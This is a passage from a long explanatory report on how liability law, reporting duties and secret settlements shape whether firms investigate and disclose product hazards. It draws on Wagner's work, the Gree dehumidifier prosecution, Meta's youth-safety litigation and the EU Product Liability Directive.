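The kind of harm also affects which cases become known. An airbag that throws metal into a driver's neck leaves little doubt about the cause, but heart attacks are common, and no doctor could have told from one patient whether Vioxx had caused hers. Hazards that slightly raise the rate of a common illness are probably the easiest to hide, so few appear in the record. Cases also reach the public more readily when someone writes an incriminating email or leaks a file, as happened with Meta's research on its younger users. A firm whose managers discussed the danger only by telephone would leave much less evidence.

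Researchers have had more success measuring hidden accounting fraud than hidden product hazards. When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used that scrutiny to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. Nobody has a comparable figure for product hazards, and a similar study would need an event that opened many firms' safety files at once, whether or not the firms were under suspicion.

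## Does punishing knowledge teach firms not to look?

DuPont's study of pregnant workers and GM's switch tests hurt both companies once plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them. A manager who reads about those cases might conclude that a firm should act quickly on a bad result, or that it is safer not to look for one. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) argued that American tort law pushes chemical makers toward ignorance of their products' hazards.

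### How a study becomes evidence for the other side

Wagner was writing about latent harms, such as cancers that appear decades after exposure. The plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not caused her illness, and every court expects some scientific research showing that it can. If nobody has studied the chemical, she loses before the court considers whether its maker was careful. Courts don't distinguish between questions that science cannot answer and questions that nobody has paid to answer. Proving that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, and no one could expect a firm to do that. Firms can afford basic screening, but the plaintiff loses whether the missing research was infeasible or affordable.

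A maker that runs a study and finds harm gives plaintiffs the proof of causation they lacked. The study also shows what the maker knew, which helps plaintiffs prove carelessness and seek punitive damages. Some states excuse a maker whose research matched the best science of its day, but plaintiffs can often choose where to sue. Even there, the maker has no defence if a jury thinks its testing fell slightly short, and the test results can still be used in court.

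Suppose a firm thinks there is a one in five chance that its cleaning solvent causes liver disease after years of exposure. If it does, workers already exposed will suffer $100 million of harm, and future workers will suffer another $100 million unless the firm spends $15 million to change the formula. A study to settle the question would cost $2 million. Victims would recover 60 percent of their losses if they had the firm's study, but only 5 percent without one.

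If the firm doesn't test, it expects to pay 20% × 5% × $200m = $2 million. If it tests and finds harm, it will change the formula, because that is cheaper than paying future victims. Its expected cost is then

$2m + 20% × ($15m + 60% × $100m) = $17 million

So the firm is $15 million better off without the study. Counting the victims' losses, the total expected cost is $40 million without the study and $25 million with it, so society is $15 million worse off if the firm skips it.

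The result depends on the harm being slow and hard to trace. If the solvent burned skin within minutes, victims would not need a study and might recover 60 percent either way. The firm would expect to pay $24 million if it didn't test and $17 million if it did, so it would test. Wagner accepted that her argument may not hold for immediate injuries, or for rare diseases that point to a single cause.

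Steven Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn about risks. Wagner replied that Shavell wrongly assumed victims could prove their cases from other sources. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, traced the disagreement to a single assumption in Shavell's model, that a firm's investigation does not affect its chance of being caught.

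The evidence that firms choose ignorance to avoid liability is weaker than the theory. Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for over 80 percent of chemicals in commerce, and the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found basic safety facts missing for most of the important ones. But firms would also skip tests that cost money and brought in no sales, whatever the liability rule. A more informative 1984 comparison by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, found enough research to at least partially assess the hazards of 94 percent of pesticides and 92 percent of drugs, but of only about 10 percent of unregulated chemicals. Makers of all three could be sued, so the difference probably comes from the tests that regulators demanded. Liability alone had not produced much testing, though that doesn't prove it had discouraged any.

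Regulation can also penalise knowledge. Under the federal chemicals law as it stood in 1997, a maker that reported worrying results risked demands for more tests or limits on sales. Only about 17 percent of makers' notices for new chemicals contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner (2004) added that firms pay to discredit public research on their products when the stakes are high.

At least one company did shut down research. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, which suggested that it was addictive. The company had him withdraw a paper that a journal had accepted, and in 1984 it closed his laboratory. DeNoble told Congress in 1994 that the company had worried about smokers' lawsuits. This is one side's account of the motive, but the timing fits, since an important smoker's lawsuit had begun in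 1983.

### Holding firms to what they should have known

The leading case on constructive knowledge is the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew that the dust was bad for him, but he and his fellow workers believed that it dissolved in the lungs. He died of asbestos disease before the trial, and the federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the makers of the insulation. The court held that a maker must at least "keep abreast of the scientific knowledge" about its product and must also test it.

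The makers could not claim ignorance, because doctors had reported asbestosis since 1924 and had found it in American insulation workers by 1934. According to a summary of the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the firms had neither tested their products nor used knowledge that had been public for more than 30 years.

Borel won because other people had done the research, whereas nobody outside Halden had studied its switch. Published research can also be misleading. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis, but 95 percent of the workers had spent less than ten years in the trade, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear.

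The duty to test is supposed to cover products that nobody else has studied. But as Wagner pointed out, a maker that breaks this duty still escapes liability if the plaintiff cannot prove that the product made her ill, and she often can't because the maker ran no tests. In the solvent example, a jury might readily agree that the firm should have tested, but that would not raise the 5 percent, which reflects how hard it is to prove what caused the disease.

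Wilful blindness is a doctrine from criminal law that treats people as knowing what they took care not to find out. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a patent dispute in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The Court held that wilful blindness requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it.

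That test would probably cover an executive who hears that a rival's nearly identical solvent is poisonous and cancels his own study. It would not cover the firm in the example, because a one in five chance is not a high probability. It also would not easily cover a firm that never planned a study. Even when the doctrine applies, it only establishes what the firm knew, so the plaintiff still has to prove that the product caused her illness.

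Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof, so that a maker that had skipped basic testing would have to show that its product did not cause the illness. Some courts already do something similar when a defendant has destroyed medical records or other central evidence. A firm that shreds a study can therefore end up worse off than one that never ran it. In the example, the solvent maker would run the study if it expected that not testing would make it pay for more than 42.5 percent of the harm. The drawback is that the maker of an untested but harmless solvent could have to pay for liver disease that had other causes.

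*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on law professor Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", under which a court would make a defendant pay for research into the harm it may have caused. American courts have not generally adopted Lahav's remedy or Wagner's proposal.

European law deals with the problem before the product is sold. Since 2007, the EU's REACH regulation has barred firms from making or importing a tonne or more of a chemical a year unless they register safety data on it, and larger volumes require more data. Congress moved partway toward this approach in 2016 by making it easier for the EPA to order tests without first showing that a chemical might be dangerous. A firm under such rules cannot profit from skipping the required tests, but it may still have a reason not to run any others.

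### Making it safe to look

Another approach is to stop plaintiffs and regulators from using what a firm finds out about itself. In 1970 a federal trial judge in Washington kept the minutes of a hospital's staff reviews of patient deaths out of a malpractice suit, reasoning that doctors would not speak frankly otherwise. Lawyers used that decision to argue for a general "self-critical analysis" privilege covering any candid internal review.

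Most courts have refused to recognise a legal privilege for companies' internal safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a shipping company to give an injured sailor the minutes of its safety committee. The court thought companies would keep holding such reviews anyway, mainly to avoid accidents that lead to lawsuits. That reasoning is persuasive for a slippery deck, since a sailor who falls knows what hurt him, but less so for a chemical whose victims may never learn what made them ill and so may never sue.

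A privilege would not solve the solvent maker's problem either, because it would remove much of the pressure to fix a hazard along with the penalty for knowing about it. If plaintiffs could not obtain the study, a firm that found harm would save only $5 million in damages by changing the formula, and the change costs $15 million. The firm would keep selling the old solvent whatever the study found, so it would still choose not to spend $2 million on the study.

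State legislatures were more receptive than judges, at least for environmental audits, in which a firm checks whether it is obeying pollution law. Firms complained that regulators had fined companies such as the brewer Coors for problems the companies had found and reported themselves. By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept audit documents out of court, gave immunity for violations that a firm reported and corrected, or did both. The EPA objected to the broader laws as "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states that had passed them.

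The EPA's own audit policy, which dates from 1995, reduces fines but offers no privilege. A fine has one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that takes away what the firm saved by breaking the law. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 and cooperated. It waives 75 percent of that part if the firm found the violation some other way but met the other conditions. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

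Pfaff and Sanchirico compared violations disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The 137 audit cases covered about 3,400 violations. The fines below are those the EPA proposed before any reduction for disclosure.

| | Audit policy | Ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Average fine per violation, agency cases | $5,674 | $17,800 |
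| Average fine per violation, court cases | – | $527,236 |

Firms mostly used the policy to disclose paperwork violations. In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed more than 500 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The way the EPA calculates fines may explain part of this. Suppose a firm faces a fine F, the gravity part is a share x of it, and the firm thinks the EPA has a chance p of finding the violation unaided. If the EPA waives the gravity part for firms that report, reporting costs F(1 − x) and silence costs pF on average, so the firm reports only if x is greater than 1 − p. The EPA waived $2.38 million of GTE's fine, or 98 percent, leaving the $52,264 GTE had saved by not filing. Such a firm should report even if it thinks the EPA has only a 3 percent chance of finding out. But if a firm has saved so much by not installing a filter that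 the gravity part is only 40 percent of its fine, it should report only if it thinks the EPA has more than a 60 percent chance of catching it.

There are other possible explanations. Paperwork violations may be cheaper to find. Admitting to illegal emissions can also help private plaintiffs, whom the EPA's leniency does not bind. Some firms may confess to minor violations to distract the agency from major ones. It is also unknown how many firms audited themselves, fixed what they found and told nobody. The EPA's files do not record those safety improvements.

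In an earlier model, Pfaff and Sanchirico (*Environmental Self-Auditing*, 2000) proposed tying fines to how hard a firm had investigated. If an audit triples the chance that a regulator finds a violation, cutting the fine to a third keeps the firm's expected fine the same as if it had not audited. The firm does not have to report anything, but the regulator has to work out how much the audit raised the chance of finding the violation, which is hard.

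Researchers disagree about whether the threat of enforcement makes firms more willing to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions: Self-Policing in the Shadow of the Regulator* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if disclosure gave them immunity from prosecution. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that did not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased its use. But the companies in the second group had been caught violating the law, so many had presumably been inspected, which would make an effect of inspections hard to see. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that companies mainly used the policy to disclose violations of reporting requirements.

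### Meta's research on its users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs researchers who study how its products affect people. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and securities regulators. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company, then called Facebook, replied that the press had misread the research. It said that on 11 of 12 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the teenage girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

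In September 2025 current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed Meta's lawyers screening, editing and sometimes vetoing studies of children's safety in virtual reality after the leak. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, testified that the company had ordered staff to delete evidence from an interview in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta said that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

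In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold some of its lawyers' communications with researchers. The lawyers had advised staff to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers. The judge relied on the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from legal advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

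School districts suing Meta made a different allegation in court papers that became public in November 2025. They said a 2020 project had found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta then ended the work. A company spokesman said Meta had stopped the study because the method was flawed. If the school districts are right, Meta stopped looking before the leak and before most of the lawsuits.

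### What the 2026 cases were for

On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million. According to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, the jury accepted that Meta had made misleading statements and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and children's mental health. Former employees testified, and jurors saw internal reports. But state agents had also posed as children online, so the state's case did not rest only on Meta's research.

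The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from age six and Instagram from age eleven. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent. Her lawyers showed the jury Meta memos about attracting "tweens" and about how often 11-year-olds came back to Instagram. Meta said it would appeal both March verdicts, and Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles one.

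In the second phase of the New Mexico case, a judge was to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay for remedies. Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026) reported the court's order on 6 August. The $567 million was to address harms to young people, whereas the March penalty was for misleading consumers.

On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states. The agreement ended a trial over teenage social media addiction, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

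In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found in September that Meta had misled consumers about privacy, and in October Meta was ordered to pay $25 billion (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*, 2026). That is by far the largest of these sums, but it was not a penalty for concealing research on children.

A company could draw opposite lessons from the verdicts on children's safety. The March penalty in New Mexico was for the gap between what Meta knew and what it told the public, and a company can close that gap by saying more or by knowing less. Knowing less would have helped less in Los Angeles, where the case was about how the companies had designed their apps and the most damaging memos were about attracting young users. But it might have made punitive damages, which were half of the award, harder to win.

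As of the end of November 2026, there appears to be no published evidence that firms have cut internal safety research because of these cases. The allegations about Meta's lawyers concern the years before the verdicts, and Meta disputes them. Its figure of nearly 180 studies doesn't settle the matter, because it counts only approved studies and leaves out any that lawyers rejected or that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Companies rarely publish such counts and also cut research staff for other reasons, so outsiders would find it hard to detect research cuts caused by lawsuits.

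## When must a firm report a hazard or hand over its evidence?

Liability rules give a firm reasons to disclose a hazard or to hide it. Reporting statutes remove that choice, at least on paper, by requiring the firm to tell a regulator. In the United States, makers of household goods such as Halden's heaters report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), while makers of vehicles, chemicals and medical devices report to other agencies under other laws. The European Union has a general rule for consumer products, which has applied since December 2024.

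The table compares five of these duties. The American penalties are civil maximums, and most of them rise with inflation.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public or confidential | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or breaks a safety rule | 24 hours, after up to 10 days to investigate | CPSC | Generally confidential until a recall or formal complaint | $17.15 million for a related series of violations |
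| Vehicle safety law, including the TREAD Act of 2000 | A safety defect; separately, data on injuries, complaints and warranty claims | 5 working days for a defect; quarterly for the data | NHTSA | Defect reports public; much of the quarterly data confidential | About $139 million for a related series |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | 30 days; 24 hours for emergency contamination | EPA | Mostly public, apart from trade secrets | $49,772 per violation per day |
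| Medical-device reporting | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so next time | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | FDA | Public database, without patients' names | $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, before inflation |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Reason to believe a product is dangerous, or an accident causing death or serious harm | Immediately; accidents without undue delay | National authorities, through an EU portal | Firm must also warn consumers; EU publishes alerts | Each member state sets its own |

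Some of these triggers leave more to the firm's judgment than others. A device maker must report a death that its device may have contributed to, even if it doubts that the device was at fault. A carmaker's five days start when it decides that a defect exists, which gives it a reason to delay the decision. NHTSA therefore holds that the five days can also start when the carmaker should have decided.

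A firm cannot avoid its duty to report under section 15(b) by ignoring complaints. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the CPSC treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by checking them with due care. If the information is unclear, the firm may investigate, ordinarily for no more than 10 days. Halden's engineer found the sticking switch in March 2025, so Halden had to report it by about mid-April, seven months before the fires in November. But if Halden had cancelled its tests and nobody had complained, it would have had nothing to report.

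### What plaintiffs can do with a report

A firm can report under section 15(b) and deny in the same letter that its product is defective. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, reportable information does not automatically indicate a substantial hazard. The CPSC must ordinarily notify a maker before publishing information about it. It also generally cannot release a section 15(b) report until it has agreed on a remedy with the firm or filed a complaint, unless the firm consents or the public needs to know sooner.

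Those limits bind the agency but not the courts, so an injured owner who sues can ask for the firm's own copy of the report in discovery.

Congress gave more protection to reports under section 37 of the same Act. A maker must file one if three lawsuits over death or grievous injury from the same model end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within a two-year period. Plaintiffs cannot obtain these reports through discovery. Under another rule, a report that a child has choked on a small part does not count as an admission of liability.

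A victim generally can't sue a firm merely for failing to report to the CPSC. A federal appeals court held in *Drake v. Honeywell* (1986) that the reporting rules create no private right to sue, and most courts have agreed. Halden's victims would have to rely on ordinary claims, such as failure to warn.

Vehicle defect reports are public, and they lead to recalls. Some courts let plaintiffs show jurors the recall letter, but the plaintiff must still prove that her own car had the defect. Medical device reports are public too, although under FDA rules they are not necessarily an admission that the device caused the injury. Congress barred private plaintiffs from using most hospital reports as evidence, but did not extend that protection to manufacturers.

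Reporting a hazard probably hurts chemical makers most, since plaintiffs may have no other proof of what made them ill. In Europe a report adds less to a plaintiff's case, because the firm usually has to warn its customers about the danger anyway.

### The Gree dehumidifiers

Two Californian companies, one of them Gree USA, imported dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree Electric Appliances. Charley Loh was chief executive and part owner of both companies, and Simon Chu was their chief administrative officer. Prosecutors describe what the two men knew in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), using emails and other exhibits from their trial.

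By July 2012 Loh knew that some dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. He and Chu sent the CPSC's recall handbook to company officers and discussed the penalties for withholding information. On 19 September they met Gree's representatives and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Their lawyer warned them they had to report, and an outside laboratory confirmed the hazard. They kept selling the dehumidifiers, falsely certified as meeting the standards of UL, a private safety-testing organisation.

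Loh and Chu finally reported to the CPSC in March and April 2013, but they left out the defects and said the dehumidifiers were "safe for use as intended". They stopped selling them in June and later received more than $6 million in bonuses for their dehumidifier work. A recall in September covered more than 2.2 million units, and their companies had sold over 1.8 million of them.

Between January and April 2013 alone, the two companies sold 285,596 dehumidifiers to retailers. The delay also caused harm years later. One couple bought a dehumidifier in December 2012, three months after the September meeting. It caught fire in September 2017, four years after the recall, and did at least $528,300 of damage to their home. The recalled models have been linked to more than 450 fires and possibly four deaths.

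Three Gree companies agreed to pay a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 (CPSC, *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty*, 2016). The previous record was $4.3 million, and the law firm Mintz described the new penalty as the legal maximum (*CPSC Obtains Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty*, 2016). In a later criminal case, the Chinese manufacturer and its Hong Kong affiliate accepted a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021, under which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to agreed terms. Gree USA pleaded guilty and received a $500,000 fine in 2023. The criminal resolution totalled $91 million, including restitution, with credit for the civil penalty already paid.

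Prosecutors put the lowest retail price at $170, so the dehumidifiers sold from January to April 2013 were worth at least $48.6 million at retail. The civil penalty was less than a third of that, while the $91 million was almost twice as much. The sales figure is revenue, not profit, and the companies had to refund owners who responded to the recall. Still, a firm that expected only the civil penalty might have thought the delay worthwhile.

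Since 2008, prosecutors have been able to charge directors, officers and agents who knowingly and wilfully break the reporting duty (Jones Day, *Landmark Enforcement Under US CPSA Leads to Sentencing of Corporate Executives*, 2025). In November 2023 a jury convicted the executives, Loh and Chu, of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors wanted ten years in prison for Loh and a fine of at least $250,000. In June 2025 the judge gave him 40 months and a $12,000 fine, and gave Chu 38 months and a $5,000 fine. They were the first executives criminally prosecuted for failing to report, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

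Loh's lawyer told the court that the Chinese parent company had pressed his client to delay the recall and that its executives had been treated leniently, Courthouse News reported. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) says both men appealed. If prison is what deters managers, the case may do less to deter those who live outside the United States.

### How many firms comply

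Nobody knows what share of reportable hazards firms report, and some failures to report take many years to emerge. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer of air conditioners, told the CPSC in November 2010 that it knew of two fires, though it knew of at least 16. A woman died in a fire in 2016, and the recall came in 2021. Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) reports a civil penalty of $16.025 million, the maximum, and a criminal fine of $8 million. In June 2026 the manufacturer Daikin agreed to pay $8.5 million for failing to promptly report a hazard in air conditioners after receiving more than a dozen reports of fires between 2017 and 2023.

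Because civil penalties are capped, they are smallest per unit for the firms that have sold the most. Royal Sovereign sold about 33,000 air conditioners, and its penalty came to roughly $485 for each. Gree's penalty came to about $7 for each of the 2.2 million dehumidifiers in the 2013 recall.

In 1991 the EPA offered chemical makers reduced penalties, with a ceiling on each firm's total, for handing over studies they should already have reported under section 8(e). More than a hundred firms sent in about 10,000 studies, which gives a rough idea of how much they had kept back. Some of these studies may not have been reportable, because the ceiling gave firms a reason to include doubtful cases.

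Data on timing are better for medical devices because each report should give the date the maker learned of the event. Everhart and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports that makers filed between September 2019 and the end of 2022. The FDA received 71 percent within 30 days and 9 percent more than six months late. Most of the rest lacked a usable date. These figures leave out events that makers never reported.

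Enforcement also depends on the CPSC, which has become less independent. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld President Trump's dismissal of three of its commissioners, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026). The dismissals have not stopped penalties altogether, since the Daikin settlement came after them.

### Europe's order to disclose evidence

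Most European courts don't offer discovery as broad as American courts do, so an injured person may never see a firm's test results. The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 gives claimants a way to ask for them. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Under it, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault.

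A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The manufacturer may rebut this presumption, and the claimant must still prove the injury and its cause.

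The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link once the claimant shows it is likely.

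Suppose Halden sells a heater in Spain in 2027 and it burns down a flat. At the family's request, the court orders Halden to hand over its test reports, and Halden refuses. The court will then presume a defect, which is roughly what the reports would have proved. Halden may therefore lose little in this case by refusing, and it keeps the reports from other victims. The order has more force when the evidence is mixed, because a firm that might win on its documents has a reason to produce them.

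A disclosure order is less useful against a firm that never tested. The solvent maker's victims would have to rely on the presumption for complex cases and would still need evidence that a causal link was likely.

The directive also requires courts to consider any recall when deciding whether a product was defective, whereas the American federal rule on later repairs generally excludes evidence of a recall made after the injury. A European recall may therefore strengthen past victims' claims, as in Ben-Shahar's model.

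Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. About a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many states were lagging. A directive does not by itself bind private firms, so victims in a state that misses the deadline will have to sue under the existing law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

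### Confidential settlements

Firms often offer plaintiffs money to keep the evidence they obtain private, and plaintiffs may agree. A judge may also seal the records. *Why secrecy matters in product liability*, a blog post by the court-reporting company Esquire Solutions, gives the example of a Goodyear tyre, made from 1996 to 2003, that failed on motorhomes. Injured families sued as early as 2003, but NHTSA did not open an investigation until 2017, and Goodyear recalled the tyres in 2022.

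Critics of secret settlements argue that openness helps other victims learn they have a claim, prevents further injuries and lets plaintiffs share evidence. Defenders reply that shared evidence encourages nuisance suits, that secrecy protects trade secrets and personal details, and that many cases would not settle without it. Daughety and Reinganum (2002) found that later victims can't assume the worst of a firm that settles in secret, because the first plaintiff's demand obscures how culpable the firm is.

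Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, modelled how secret settlements affect product safety. In their model, a firm learns from complaints how dangerous its product is, then decides whether to replace the design or keep selling it. New buyers can see how many people the product has hurt if settlements are open, but must infer its safety from the price if settlements are secret.

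Suppose the product is a ride-on mower worth $2,000 to a buyer. Designs injure between 0 and 20 percent of users, with an average of 10 percent, and an injury costs the user $1,000. A victim with enough evidence settles for that amount, and each side spends $200 on the settlement. Three-quarters of victims have enough evidence if settlements are open, but only a quarter do if they are secret. The firm replaces a design if its injury rate is above

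m + c / L

Here m is the average injury rate, c is the cost per customer of a new design, and L is the victim's loss plus the expected costs of settling. L is $1,300 if the firm is open and $1,100 if it is secretive. If c is $28.60, an open firm replaces designs that injure more than 12.2 percent of users, while a secretive firm replaces only those that injure more than 12.6 percent.

That difference is small and comes only from the costs of settling, because buyers already pay less for a mower that they expect to hurt them. Secrecy does more damage by reducing sales of safe mowers. Buyers are wary of high prices because a firm with a dangerous mower might be copying the price of a safe one. If a firm can earn up to $500 a unit by using its spare capacity elsewhere, a firm whose mower never injures anyone sells to only 93 percent of its potential customers. Average safety therefore falls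 even if secrecy does not weaken any victim's case.

The firm in this example earns about $4 more per customer over the two periods with secrecy than with openness. If secrecy did not make claims harder to prove, the firm would earn about $32 more with openness. Daughety and Reinganum concluded that some firms would welcome a ban on secret settlements, because it would save them the cost of proving that they hide nothing. They also found that limits on damages make openness more attractive to a firm, since buyers who expect less compensation become warier. These results all depend on buyers being suspicious when a firm stays silent.

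Some states limit secrecy. Florida bars its courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes private agreements to conceal one unenforceable. Texas presumes that court records are open, including some unfiled settlements and discovery documents that bear on public health or safety. Federal judges in South Carolina agreed to stop sealing the settlements filed with them, but parties can avoid that rule by not filing their settlements. A maker can also settle secretly with victims in states that have no such rules. However, secret settlements still count towards the three lawsuits that oblige a maker to report to the CPSC under section 37.

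## How do courts punish a firm that hid a known hazard?

A regulator's fine goes to the government, so people injured by a hidden hazard have to bring their own claims. In most American states they can ask for punitive damages as well as compensation. They can also sue over the concealment itself, although that claim is harder to win against a product maker than it may seem.

### Suing over the silence

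Fraudulent concealment is fraud by withholding information. The rules vary by state, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the firm knew a material fact (one that would matter to a reasonable person's decision), had a duty to disclose it to her, and kept quiet in order to deceive her. She must also prove that she relied on the firm's silence and suffered a loss as a result.

The family that bought a Halden heater in June 2025, three months after the engineer's test, had a fire that November. The test report shows what Halden knew, and a fire hazard is plainly material. The family can also easily prove its loss, but duty, intent and reliance are harder to prove.

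In an ordinary sale, the seller doesn't have to disclose unfavorable facts. California courts make exceptions when a seller tells a half-truth, actively hides a fact or has exclusive knowledge of it, but they usually require some dealing between the two sides. Halden's buyers may not meet that requirement, because Halden sells through shops. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017), a California appeal court overturned a concealment verdict against the maker of a cold-therapy device that had injured a patient's skin, because she got the device through her surgeon and had no dealings with the maker. In *Dhital v. Nissan* (2022), another panel let buyers of a car with a faulty transmission proceed with their concealment claim, because they alleged that the dealer was Nissan's agent and that the car came with Nissan's own warranty.

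To prove intent, the family needs evidence that Halden meant to mislead its customers. An email between executives about protecting winter sales would be strong evidence, but a report that nobody above the engineer read would not. Much of the record on GM's ignition switch looks more like the unread report.

Reliance is hard to prove when a firm stayed silent, because the buyer has no statement to point to. Courts ask instead whether she would have learned of the danger if the firm had disclosed it, and whether she would then have acted differently. A buyer who throws away leaflets unopened may fail that test. A buyer's upstairs neighbours have even more difficulty showing reliance, because they bought nothing and made no decision that the firm's silence could have influenced, so they will usually have to sue in negligence.

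Most injured people rely on a failure-to-warn claim because it requires no proof of deceit. Plaintiffs add a concealment claim for its other advantages. A buyer who overpaid for a faulty product but was not injured may be able to recover the overpayment, many states do not reduce a fraud award because the victim was careless, and proof of fraud can allow punitive damages.

Employees can sometimes sue their employer only for concealment. Workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays injured employees without a lawsuit, normally bars them from suing their employer. Reba Rudkin worked for 29 years at a Johns-Manville asbestos plant in Pittsburg, California. In 1980 the California Supreme Court held that Rudkin could not sue over the exposure to asbestos. But it allowed a suit alleging that the company knew Rudkin was ill from the dust and hid this, which let the disease get worse.

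### Stopping the clock

Every state limits how long a victim has to sue, often to two or three years. Concealment can extend the limit. If a firm hid the facts a victim needed to know she had a claim, courts in most states count the time only from when she discovered them, or should have discovered them with reasonable diligence. Illinois gives her five years from the discovery.

In many states, the deadline to sue over a slow-developing disease starts running when the victim learns of the illness and its cause. Concealment therefore matters most under a statute of repose, which sets a final date for lawsuits whether or not anyone could have known about the harm by then. Florida's statute ends most product claims 12 years after the first buyer receives the product, but the period stops running while the maker's senior managers know of the defect and take affirmative steps to conceal it. Silence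 may not count as an affirmative step. Fitting a changed switch under the old part number, as GM did, looks much more like one, but an engineer approved that change, and Florida's exception depends on what senior managers knew and did.

Florida bars fraud suits filed more than 12 years after the fraud. Stuart Hess died of lung cancer in 1997 after decades of smoking, and his widow sued Philip Morris. Her claim counted as part of a class action that smokers had filed in May 1994. A jury awarded her $5 million in punitive damages for fraudulent concealment, but an appeal court overturned the award because she had not shown that her husband relied on the company's silence after May 1982, 12 years before the class action was filed. The Florida Supreme Court disagreed in 2015. It counted the 12 years from the company's last act of concealment, so the period does not start while a company is still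 hiding the dangers.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive ends the right to claim ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, even if the maker hid the hazard.

### What a jury has to find

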